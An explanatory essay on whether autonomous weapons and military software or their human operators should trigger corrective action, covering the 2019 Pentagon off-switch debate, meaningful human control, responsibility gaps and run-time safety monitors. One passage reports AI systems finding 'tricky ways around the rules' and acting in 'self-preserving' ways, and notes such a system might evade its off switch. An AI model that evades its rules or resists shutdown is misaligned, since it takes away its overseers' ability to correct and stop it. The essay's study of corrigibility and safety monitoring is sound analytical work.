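# Who should trigger corrective action in autonomous weapons and military software: the system or its operators

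## What corrective action means and who can trigger it

A corrective action is any step that stops, redirects, restores or changes an autonomous weapon or other military software because it has begun to behave in a way its users did not intend, or is about to. The trigger is the decision to start that action. A human operator can make the decision, or engineers can build the system to start the action automatically. Armed forces, weapons engineers, lawyers and arms-control groups disagree about which arrangement is safer.

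### The off-switch debate of 2019

On 31 October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of technology executives and academics that advises the US Department of Defense, voted on five ethical principles for military AI. One of them, "Governable", dealt with systems that go wrong after the armed forces have deployed them. According to the Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the debate "swirled around the 'off switch question'". All voted in favour at the end.

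The draft before the Board called for AI systems able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". It did not specify who would do this and, taken literally, gave the job to the AI system itself. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) accordingly described the draft as a call for military AI to diagnose its own faults, which it said the AI of the time could not do. Milo Medin, a Board member and Google vice president, told reporters that the draft had also allowed a human to switch systems off. Some members still thought it left too much to chance, as Klare reported in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). The Board therefore changed the principle's closing words to call for the ability "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

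Accounts of the argument differ mainly about what Hillis wanted. Defense Daily (2019) quoted him asking that every Pentagon AI system allow "deactivation by a human if it's required", and credited Schmidt with proposing that the text include both human and automatic deactivation. Hillis's colleague Medin similarly recalled in Breaking Defense that Hillis had felt strongly that the word "human" should be there. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, however, reports that Hillis wanted a switch that works either automatically or manually. The Defense Daily version probably deserves more weight because it quotes Hillis directly and Medin's recollection supports it, whereas Federal News Network paraphrased him and may have confused the amended text with his request.

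Observers also read the amendment differently. C4ISRNET presented it as a last-minute change to stress human deactivation. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, from a university research centre, puts humans and automatic processes on an equal footing. This is closer to the text, which joins the two with "or", so an operator's switch or an automatic cut-out alone is enough for a weapon to comply. Hillis got his word into the principle, but the Board did not adopt the rule he seems to have asked for, a human off switch on every system.

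The Pentagon adopted its own version on 24 February 2020. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the requirement as "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Pentagon had dropped the words "human or automated" and "escalatory". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers and said the final language kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's advice, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020).

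His description is accurate as far as permitted designs go. The Board's "or" had already let designers choose either route, so deleting the phrase did not change which designs were allowed. But the phrase had contained the only mention of a human switching a system off. Shanahan's own explanation, reported by PBS, was that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, and he did not specify who or what would trigger it. A separate principle still makes personnel responsible for using "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but it does not mention switching systems off.

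Neither version guarantees that a system can always be shut off completely. The Defense Innovation Board explained in a footnote to the supporting volume of its *AI Principles* that the department might already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. The principles have since lost prominence. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

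### Four kinds of action and three stages

Corrective action can mean stopping, redirecting, restoring or modifying a system. Stopping a system means disengaging it, by breaking off an attack, or deactivating it, by shutting the machine down. Redirecting it means keeping it running with another task, place or target. Restoring it means returning it to an earlier condition in which it worked, for example by restarting a sensor or reloading the previous version of its software. Modifying it means giving it new settings, new code or a retrained model. When the system makes such a change to itself, this is called self-modification.

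Every corrective action has three stages: detecting the fault, triggering the correction, and carrying it out. A human or a machine can perform each stage, which makes eight possible arrangements, and debates about "human control" often fail to distinguish them. When an operator sees an error on a screen and presses an abort button, the operator has detected the fault and triggered the correction, while the machine carries it out. The Board described another arrangement in its supporting volume. A system that detects it has left the conditions it was built for may need to "reach back" to an operator for guidance, in which case the machine detects the fault and the human triggers the correction. In other cases, the Board added, the system may have to halt on its own, which leaves all three stages to the machine.

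The Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, asked the Board for a fully automatic rule of this kind. Klare reported that it wanted human control over all weapons and wanted autonomous systems to deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators. People would write this rule in advance, but it is a machine trigger in the sense used here because nobody would decide anything when the link fails. Support for machine triggers therefore does not come only from those who want more autonomy in weapons.

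Michael McQuade, the Carnegie Mellon University vice president who presented the principles to the Board, told reporters that it mattered most to have a method for detecting unintended behaviour and deactivating the system, and that whether the machine or people do it is "probably not as relevant", Defense Daily reported. That is reasonable for a statement of principle covering everything from personnel databases to missiles, but for any particular weapon the choice has consequences that his view leaves out. A human trigger is useful only if a person learns of the fault, understands it, and has a working link and enough time. A machine trigger needs none of these, but it depends entirely on correct detection, and no person can stop a false alarm from taking effect. Medin tries to make that detection dependable by having a separate, simpler component supervise the complex one.

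### The loop, meaningful human control and the control problem

Military writers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, and on the loop if the system acts unless they override it. A person who can neither approve nor override the system's actions after launch is out of the loop.

Whether an operator is in, on or out of the loop determines who authorises the use of force, and partly determines who can trigger corrective action. An operator in the loop can stop an attack by withholding approval. An operator on the loop can override the system, which is a corrective action triggered by a human. When the operator is out of the loop, only the machine can make corrections during the mission, and people can act only before launch or after the mission.

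People in the debate use the phrases loosely. The Board wrote that humans "cannot be 'in the loop' all the time", because of the cost and the scale and speed of operations. Schmidt, its chair, nonetheless told the press that there was a line that should not be crossed, because doing so would violate "this notion of a human in the loop", as Federal News Network reported. He appears to have meant human authority and responsibility in general, whereas the Board meant approval of each action.

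A similar gap opened in April 2026, when the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the new text as anticipating a move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, future warfare may also require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present, but the reply does not identify who would be able to correct the future systems.

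A 2012 Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon can be autonomous whether a human is on the loop or out of it. Tan noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the term remains in dispute. The term also covers technology older than machine learning. Niewood (2019) pointed out in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board’s Project on AI Principles* that many air-to-air missiles find their own aimpoint when the seeker switches on in flight.

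Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to direct its use of force and to answer for it. Its exact meaning is disputed. Official American policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment", which the anthropologist Lucy Suchman described to PBS as "open to a lot of interpretations".

The control problem is how to ensure that a capable system keeps doing what its users intend and lets them correct it when it does not. Hillis told the Board that AI systems in his own work had found "very tricky ways around the rules" he set, and that their behaviour was sometimes "self-preserving". A system that can work around its rules may also work around its off switch, whoever holds the switch. Researchers therefore treat corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction, as a property to test in its own right.

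### A worked example

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into it. In this invented case, a brigade has sent twelve over a valley to find rocket launchers. Each carries a classifier, which is software that labels objects in the camera image. Technicians loaded a new version last week, and snow has fallen since. The new version begins to label tractors with trailers as launchers. The munitions attack without asking for approval, but one operator is "on the loop", meaning that the operator watches their video and can override them.

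| Corrective action | What it would be here | Human trigger | Machine trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Break off the dive, disarm the warhead and crash in an empty field | The operator recognises a tractor and presses abort | The munition passes a preset limit, such as the edge of the permitted area |
| Redirect | Climb away and circle, or search another part of the valley | The operator orders the munition to hold or move | Camera and heat sensor disagree about the object, and the munition returns to its holding pattern |
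| Restore | Go back to last month's classifier, which had a good record in snow | The operator or a technician selects the old version | The old version runs in the background, and repeated disagreement with the new one brings it back into use |
| Modify | Retrain the classifier on snow scenes, or raise the certainty it needs before an attack | Engineers collect the video, retrain and test the classifier, and an officer approves the new version | The classifier adjusts itself in flight from the images it is receiving |

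The four actions take very different amounts of time. A dive may last ten seconds, and in the last few the aircraft can no longer pull out. Restoring an older version could take minutes or wait until the next launch. Retraining by engineers takes days at least. Whether a human should trigger the action is therefore unlikely to have the same answer for all four. For example, someone could sensibly let the munition break off its own dive but not let it retrain itself.

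The division between the operator and machine columns is less clear once we consider how errors are detected. The operator may see only a blurred shape in a box that the classifier has labelled "launcher". An operator who relies on that label is deciding whether to intervene based on evidence from the faulty machine. Safeguards in the machine column can also depend on the classifier. If it misidentifies the tractor with high certainty, a safeguard triggered by low certainty will do nothing. A limit on the area of attack or a second sensor might still help, because neither relies on the classifier's identification.

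Then suppose that jamming cuts the video link to all twelve munitions. The operator can't use any of the human triggers in the table for the rest of the flight. Under the Arms Control Association's rule, the munitions would now deactivate. That protects the farmers, but it also lets the enemy defeat the whole group with a jammer. Without the rule, the munitions keep searching with the error uncorrected.

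Mistaken corrections also differ in how much harm they do. A needless stop wastes one munition and perhaps spares a real launcher. A bad modification can spread to the other eleven and to every munition that later receives the same software. How far a system can modify itself depends on a design choice that the Defense Innovation Board described in its definitions. A system with offline learning learns before use and is then "frozen", while a system with online learning continues to learn from new data in real time. The last entry in the table is possible only for a munition with online learning. The Board warned that such systems need checking while they run, and that this may have substantial consequences for weapons reviews, the legal examinations that a new or modified weapon undergoes before use.

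The same scheme applies to software that does not control a physical system. If a program for planning supply convoys starts to choose dangerous roads, its users can take it offline (stop), confine it to routes in the rear (redirect), go back to the previous version (restore) or repair the code (modify). Some of this is easier than with a munition, because there is no imminent explosion to prevent. But Medin told reporters that the department cannot limit the scope of a system in the cyber domain as it can in the physical world, and that linked systems may produce consequences that are harder to understand. Even a prompt stop on one machine may therefore come too late for the others.

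### Four views

Four views on who should trigger corrective action have support. The first is that human operators must trigger every correction, even if the machine detects the problem or carries out the correction. The second is that a system should also be able to stop itself when it reaches a limit that people have set, without waiting for an operator. Some engineers go further and would let a system modify itself within bounds that humans have fixed and tested beforehand. The fourth view is that no system should change after it is fielded, so that the system used in combat is exactly the one its testers approved.

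## The view that human operators must trigger every correction

The best case for requiring a human trigger for every correction runs in four steps:

1. Deciding that a weapon is going wrong means judging the situation around it, what the law allows there and what the lives at risk are worth.
2. Anyone who makes such a judgement must be able to answer for it, by giving reasons and by accepting blame or punishment.
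3. A machine cannot answer for anything in this sense.
4. A human must therefore make the decision.

The opening claim applies even to what looks like a technical fault. When one of the twelve munitions over the snowy valley dives at a tractor, its engine, camera and software may all be working as designed. The dive is an error because farmers are not lawful targets and the brigade never meant to kill them. If the munition instead finds a real launcher parked against a farmhouse, somebody has to judge whether destroying it justifies the deaths expected inside, a test that the law of war calls proportionality. A sensor might count the people in the house, but that count does not settle how much weight to give their deaths.

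Opponents of the view mostly accept that machines cannot answer for what they do. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, reject several of the stricter demands for human control, but they agree that machines are not moral agents and that the laws of war bind people. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends weapons that nobody supervises after launch, and he denies that machines decide anything. The two sides disagree about whether every correction involves a judgement that someone must answer for, and about when a person has to make that judgement.

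The conclusion can also be read in two ways. On the strict reading, only a person may trigger a correction, so a munition may not break off its own dive even if a school bus drives into view. On the milder reading, a person must always be able to trigger a correction, but the machine may trigger one too. Most of the writing on meaningful human control supports the milder reading or something weaker.

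### Three accounts of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, later developed the idea with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Their second premise is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any real sense. They say control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings;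 timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability.

Roff and Moyes apply these requirements to each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also requires weapons reviews, obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that a person must make the legal judgement for each attack, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without an order. They concede that the law does not settle how wide an area or how long a period a single attack may cover, so the munitions over the valley might be carrying out one attack or twelve.

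They support requiring a human order for every attack, but they accept that a machine may trigger the stop. They ask for some means of timely intervention, which may come from "another system, process, or human", and they allow that "timely" could mean picoseconds, far too short for a person to act. They also want malfunctioning weapons to degrade gracefully.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) give the human three jobs: to act as a fail-safe by catching mistakes the machine misses, to be someone who can be held criminally responsible, and to make life-and-death decisions as a moral agent.

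The argument for keeping a person as a fail-safe is that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. Testers have induced image-recognition systems to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, mistakes that a person would notice at once. Even a weapon that made fewer errors than soldiers overall could still make some that a soldier would have caught. This is a good reason to keep a person who can correct the weapon, but a poor one for forbidding the weapon to correct itself, since the machine may also catch errors that the person misses. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the human as covering situations that engineered fail-safes may not handle, so they expect weapons to have such devices.

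In their scheme, how much control a person needs over a weapon depends on what it is attacking, where it is and how it works. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The two highest levels apply by default, and states would have to agree on every exception.

| Level | Division of work | How a person can prevent a mistaken attack | When the scheme allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
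| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By not starting it | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By rejecting the suggestions | By default |
| 3 | A program selects and a person must approve | By withholding approval | By exception, for targets that people chose during planning, or where no civilians are present, such as the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks under supervision | By overriding it in time | By exception, for defence against incoming shells, missiles and similar objects |
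| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Only before launch | Never |

The levels describe who authorises an attack, which only partly answers who can correct one. A fire-and-forget missile that locks on to a target chosen by a person meets the highest level even if nobody can call it back, so an armed force could follow the scheme and still own weapons that no one can correct after launch. For weapons at level 4, by contrast, the scheme depends on a human trigger.

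Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, frame their account as design requirements. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Their "tracing" condition requires that an outcome always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. According to a passage that Wood quotes, that human must also have a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

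Neither condition requires an operator at the moment of action. A designer could satisfy the tracing condition years before a battle. The tracking condition seems to favour some machine triggers, because a munition that breaks off when a bus appears responds better to its users' reasons than one that waits for an operator who is watching another screen. In the passages that Wood cites, however, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are too inflexible to adjust to morally relevant changes around them. If so, a person should be able to step in. But this makes the operator's role depend on the limits of the technology, whereas the four-step argument is supposed to hold for any machine, however good.

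Wood objects that the tracking condition is too strict. A thermostat is under its owner's control because it carries out the owner's wishes, even though it does not respond to moral reasons such as a visitor's illness. A person who fires a rifle blindly into the air also controls the rifle, though criminally. Wood adds that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons. The rifle comparison is the weaker part of this reply, since the demand for responsiveness arises from weapons that search for targets after they are fired, which a bullet does not do.

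### DiNapoli's advice to the Pentagon

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes the most recent of these arguments in *The End of the Loop* (2026). He wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop and to require meaningful human control wherever AI helps to develop, select or engage targets. His proposal departs from the official American position, which has consistently rejected "human control" as an international standard.

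He objects that the meaning of "the loop" depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes switching the device on, but on the loop if it covers only controlling speed and distance. The phrase also doesn't specify what the person must do, so someone asleep at the switch would count as in the loop. Extending the requirement beyond weapons matters for military software because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover a program that only proposes targets, although a faulty proposal may lead to a mistaken strike.

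DiNapoli calls control meaningful if a human keeps "the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can have this ability as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares four earlier definitions, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Article 36, the Red Cross, and Horowitz and Scharre. All but Horowitz and Scharre's require that someone be able to intervene. DiNapoli agrees with them on this point because he thinks the requirement is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do.

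He therefore supports only part of the view. His scheme still gives a supervisor a corrective role. A woman overseeing a swarm of drones cannot follow each one, but when she learns that some have acted against her intentions, she can adjust the rest. Her correction comes after the first mistakes, and his definition does not require designers to give her a way to prevent them.

DiNapoli's article gives a good example of why deciding that a weapon is going wrong takes judgement. An armed drone follows a group of enemy fighters through a city, waits until the street is less crowded, and then fires, killing the fighters and several civilians. The deaths may be lawful, because they are not excessive for the military gain and the drone took precautions. But one block later, the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians. A monitor that checked the drone only against the law would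 have found no error. A person might have waited, though DiNapoli poses this as a question. A programmer could write a rule to wait for a clearer shot, but someone would first have to think of every such case.

The proposal might change less in practice than its title suggests. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon's testing, use of operators and supervision already amount to meaningful human control, and that Washington should adopt the term so it can shape what the term means. If he is right about current practice, adopting the term would not by itself give any operator new power to stop a weapon.

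### The responsibility gap

The claim that someone must be able to answer for a correction rests in large part on concern about what philosophers call responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The idea goes back to Andreas Matthias's 2004 work on learning machines and Robert Sparrow's 2007 work on weapons.

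Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how a court might convict nobody after an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. The commander can say that she lost control of the weapon because of a recognition error no one could have expected. Engineers can say that they could not test it against every battlefield, and the lawyers who reviewed it can say that they had only a limited part in the decision. These defences may all be true. Making the state pay compensation would help the victims, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept it as a substitute, because a criminal trial also condemns the act and punishes a person for it.

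The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks the problem is avoidable. In her view, a conscientious commander would deploy an autonomous weapon only where she could identify conditions that make its use of force permissible, and would be to blame if she deployed it elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander would need to know how the weapon will behave in that place. On a cluttered battlefield, where soldiers and other machines react to one another, she often can't know this.

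These arguments concern mistaken attacks. It can also be hard to say who decided on a mistaken correction, though this form of the problem is less familiar. Suppose one of the munitions over the valley is diving when its camera and heat sensor give conflicting readings of the target. It breaks off without an order and steers for a supposedly empty field that the planners had marked for such crashes. A family fleeing the fighting has camped there that morning, and the crash kills four of them.

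The operator ordered nothing, and the commander had ordered an attack on rocket launchers. But engineers had decided that disagreement between the sensors should end a dive, and a planner had picked the field from a map. The gap is small in this version because people chose when the correction would happen and what it would be. If the map was out of date, someone was careless in a way that armies know how to investigate. This version probably also meets the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. Criminal punishment might still fail, because a careless planner neither intended the deaths nor knew of them.

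Now suppose that the munition chooses its own crash site, using software trained on thousands of images to recognize empty ground. No person has chosen the particular field, although engineers chose the method. If the software had also kept learning since its last test, even the engineers could not say which places it would now classify as empty. The responsibility gap widens as the machine decides more of the correction. The demand for an answerable person is therefore a stronger objection to a system that redirects or modifies itself than to one that carries out a stop on terms people have set.

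DiNapoli would spread responsibility across the chain of people involved. In his example, a commander sends a drone to strike a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the blame lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone confused blue with yellow, the blame may lie with the designers and testers. If it could never tell the colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the blame perhaps lies with those who trained its operators. He concludes that meaningful human control ensures accountability, but the example shows only that investigators would know whose conduct to examine. He admits in a note that responsibility may be hard to determine in practice and that investigators would need good records. He does not explain how a designer who made an honest mistake would meet the mental element that criminal law requires.

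An operator's order would not close the gap completely either. Suppose the operator had seen the sensor warning and sent the munition to the same field. She could explain what she saw and why she acted, which matters to the family and to the army. But she too would have neither intended nor foreseen the deaths, and with a blurred picture and a few seconds to act, she may not even have been careless. A human trigger guarantees someone to question but not someone to punish, and the argument for the view is stronger if its supporters claim only the former.

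### When the human only presses a button

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who must press a button, firing a weapon, every time a light bulb comes on. A human fires each shot but has no meaningful control, because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. The same problem arises with a stop button. An operator who aborts whenever a warning lamp lights up, and at no other time, adds no judgment to the machine's output.

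Supporters of the view can accept this, since their argument requires the operator to make a judgement rather than react by reflex. Roff and Moyes exclude from the start a person who presses a button reflexively. Amoroso and Tamburrini want designers to give operators understandable information about what the machine is processing and why it proposes a target, and want armies to train operators in its likely failures. Horowitz and Scharre themselves ask for informed, conscious decisions, but they do not think the person has to see the target. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, but still judges whether the shot is lawful by combining that information with knowledge of the weapon and the situation.

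These replies save the argument, but it now requires more than an abort switch. The operator also needs evidence that does not simply repeat the machine's conclusion, and enough time to consider it. Finding out how often operators have both requires experiments and accident records.

If operators lack what they need to make a correction, requiring a human trigger can put the blame in the wrong place. DiNapoli recalls the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The ship was in a mode that let other stations take over the steering, and control passed to one of them inadvertently. The confused crew were trying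 to get it back when the ship turned into the tanker's path. The news organisation ProPublica found that no one responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone". Sailors on a ship's bridge had far more time than the operator of a diving munition will have. Requiring a human to trigger every correction, without considering what the operator can see and do, would put many operators in this position. Someone would be answerable on paper, but the people who could have prevented the fault would not be questioned.

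### Control before launch or at the moment of action

Wood, who works at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that commanders can make the necessary judgments before launch. He thinks demanding human control over each attack amounts to a disguised ban, since it would also rule out missile defences that have long operated without controversy. Horowitz and Scharre had earlier made a similar point against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted a means of rapidly aborting any attack. They observe that people have been unable to call back projectiles since they first threw rocks.

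Wood's idea of control starts with the hardware. A weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders then choose the place and time of the attack and can set the weapon to deactivate after, say, an hour. Finally, they set its targeting parameters, such as which sensors must agree, how certain an identification must be and which markings rule out a strike.

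Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or sends it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Where tanks and heavy civilian vehicles mix, she may also require visual identification. She may switch off the seismic sensor on soft ground, which muffles vibration. The weapon's strikes then follow from her choices, even though no one watches them happen. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. He thinks people need to be only in the policy loop.

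He uses the case of the button-presser against his opponents. An analyst who approves each strike but simply defers to targeting software is formally in the loop, but he argues that she is no longer exercising her own will, while a commander who thinks through the whole engagement and then launches a weapon she cannot recall is still exercising hers. This is convincing as a comparison between a bad supervisor and a good planner, but it does not show that good planning makes a good supervisor unnecessary.

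Amoroso and Tamburrini had already rejected this kind of control in 2021, under the name "boxed autonomy". Their main example is the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. The facts that made the launch lawful may change in that time, for instance if the enemy moves a mobile radar next to a school. They accept limits set in advance only where the area and the period are so small that people can reliably trace the choice of target to a human. They would accept a salvo against one particular line of tanks but not a missile that searches a "kill box" for targets, although they call the missile a borderline case. They note that Britain's Royal Air Force once had a version of the Brimstone missile that worked only in this way. It did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had it modified to let a person pick the target with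 a laser.

Wood concedes a good deal of this. He wants narrow limits in space and time, and more precautions as the gap between launch and impact grows. He excludes weapons that learn in the field and assumes that states using the rest act in good faith. On attacks, the two sides differ mainly over how large an area the weapon may operate in and how long it may stay there. Neither side would object much to a few minutes over open desert, and nine hours near villages is hard to defend under either view.

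The difference is deeper on corrections, because limits set in advance can only deal with faults that someone has foreseen. The brigade in the valley could have followed all of Wood's advice and chosen the hour and area carefully without knowing that its new classifier would label tractors with trailers as launchers in snow. Wood's answer is that a commander who knowingly accepts some risk controls her weapon, though not every outcome, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that may hold civilians. That is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but a grenade explodes within seconds, so the soldier cannot learn from the result in time to change it. In the valley, eleven munitions are still circling after the first has hit a tractor, and a supervisor who saw that strike could save the other farmers.

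A person who controls a weapon in advance can answer for it without watching it, so accountability alone does not require a human trigger at the moment of action. But someone must still be able to notice an unforeseen error and act on it. Against his own position, DiNapoli quotes a related doubt from the Red Cross, which is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during operation.

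### What the view takes away from oversight

If only people may trigger corrections, no correction can come faster than a person can decide on it. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, because people might not respond quickly enough. A human supervisor can switch such a system off, but if it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the first burst may hit before the supervisor understands what the screen shows. An automatic check could stop the system from firing in time, but the strict version of the view forbids such checks.

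In response to worries about speed, DiNapoli argues that a person does not need to review everything the machine has processed, just as a conductor does not need to play every instrument. The comparison supports his general case for human control but not the case for human-only correction, because a conductor can correct a wrong note in the next bar, while the harm from a wrongly fired missile may be impossible to undo.

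Supporters have a better reply, that weapons should be slowed down. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that human control ties the pace of attacks to human reaction times, which reduces the danger that opposing machines will set off a fight nobody intended. This works when a weapon waits for approval, but not when it attacks unless someone overrides it, because an error then continues while the operator thinks. Human-only correction is therefore most dangerous when combined with machine-speed attack. Anyone who wants the rule should also want to restrict weapons of that kind, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme does by default. The problem remains for defensive systems, which their scheme exempts.

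Under this view, there is also no way to correct a weapon during a mission once its communication link is cut. Amoroso and Tamburrini assume a working channel between people and weapons even in their exceptions, but an enemy has good reason to jam it. A weapon that needs approval for each attack will then hold its fire, which may lose a military opportunity but keeps the error harmless. A munition that people only supervise has no such safeguard, and the strict rule forbids even the automatic deactivation that the Arms Control Association wants. The munition would have to fly on with its error until the link returned or its fuel ran out, which could take hours for one with the endurance of a Harpy. A commander who accepted the rule and wanted to avoid that outcome would have to keep supervised weapons out of any area where she expected jamming.

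## The view that a system should be able to stop itself

In October 2019, Milo Medin of the Defense Innovation Board described how a military system could stop itself without diagnosing its own faults. Engineers would add a second, simpler component to block actions that the complex one must never take. Federal News Network quoted him as proposing "hardware or a dedicated processor" for this. The second component need not contain AI. According to Breaking Defense, Medin suggested conventional software with predictable IF-THEN rules, or in some cases a hardware cut-out that makes certain actions physically impossible.

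The article adds the example of the interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which blocked the machine gun only when a propeller blade was in the way. The pilot still chose the target and when to shoot, but the gear stopped the gun far faster than he could have.

The case for letting an autonomous weapon stop itself starts with the fact that a needless stop usually wastes only a munition, while a needless attack may kill people. Even a mediocre check can therefore be worth having. Suppose that a weapon hunting rocket launchers dives at tractors five times in every hundred, and that an automatic check stops half of those dives but also one in ten of the good ones. Over a hundred dives, the check would prevent two or three attacks on farmers and call off nine or ten attacks on rocket launchers. Many commanders would accept that, though one whose troops were under rocket fire might not.

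An automatic stop also does not depend on how quickly an operator reacts or on a working communications link. An armed force that adds an automatic stop can still keep the operator's abort button.

### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is a simple, separately tested component that checks a complex one while it operates, and takes over or shuts it off when it is about to cross a set limit. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, to about twenty years earlier. The US Air Force calls the wider family of methods run-time assurance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how the parts fit together.

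The complex controller does the normal work, which in a loitering munition would be recognising targets and steering towards them. The backup controller can do only one or two safe things, such as climb and circle. The monitor checks the munition's position, speed and next command against the limits, and a switch selects which controller's command goes to the engine and control surfaces.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. The monitor must therefore check whether the car can still stop, which depends on its speed as well as its distance from the wall. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop from speed *v*. At distance *d* from the wall, it is safe only while

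*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

If a car's brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second and a wall is 50 metres away, its highest safe speed is about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres an hour. The monitor should brake just before the car exceeds the safe speed for its distance from the wall. If it brakes much earlier, the car becomes useless.

The switching rule repeats the same steps many times a second:

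1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the system would be a moment later if it carried out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

The rule rejects any command that would take the system to a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe, so the backup can still work whenever the switch activates it. This holds however badly the complex controller behaves, because the monitor does not rely on the controller's inner workings. The monitor does need an accurate model of how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real machine differs significantly from that model, so designers also calculate for a range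 of disturbances, such as wind.

Engineers can do the third step in two ways. They can work out all the safe states beforehand and load them as a map, but this becomes impractical for complicated machines. Or they can have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight. This works better when the surroundings change, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes.

The designers must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. Some monitors return it as soon as the danger has passed. Others are "latched", meaning the backup stays in charge until a further condition is met, such as an operator examining the problem and handing control back. A latched monitor suits an autonomous weapon well because the machine can break off an attack by itself, but only a person can let it attack again.

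### Why engineers can test the backup

Nobody can test a neural network in every situation it might face in war. Ordinary testing also falls far short of the standard for critical equipment. In commercial aviation, for example, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can run test flights for that long.

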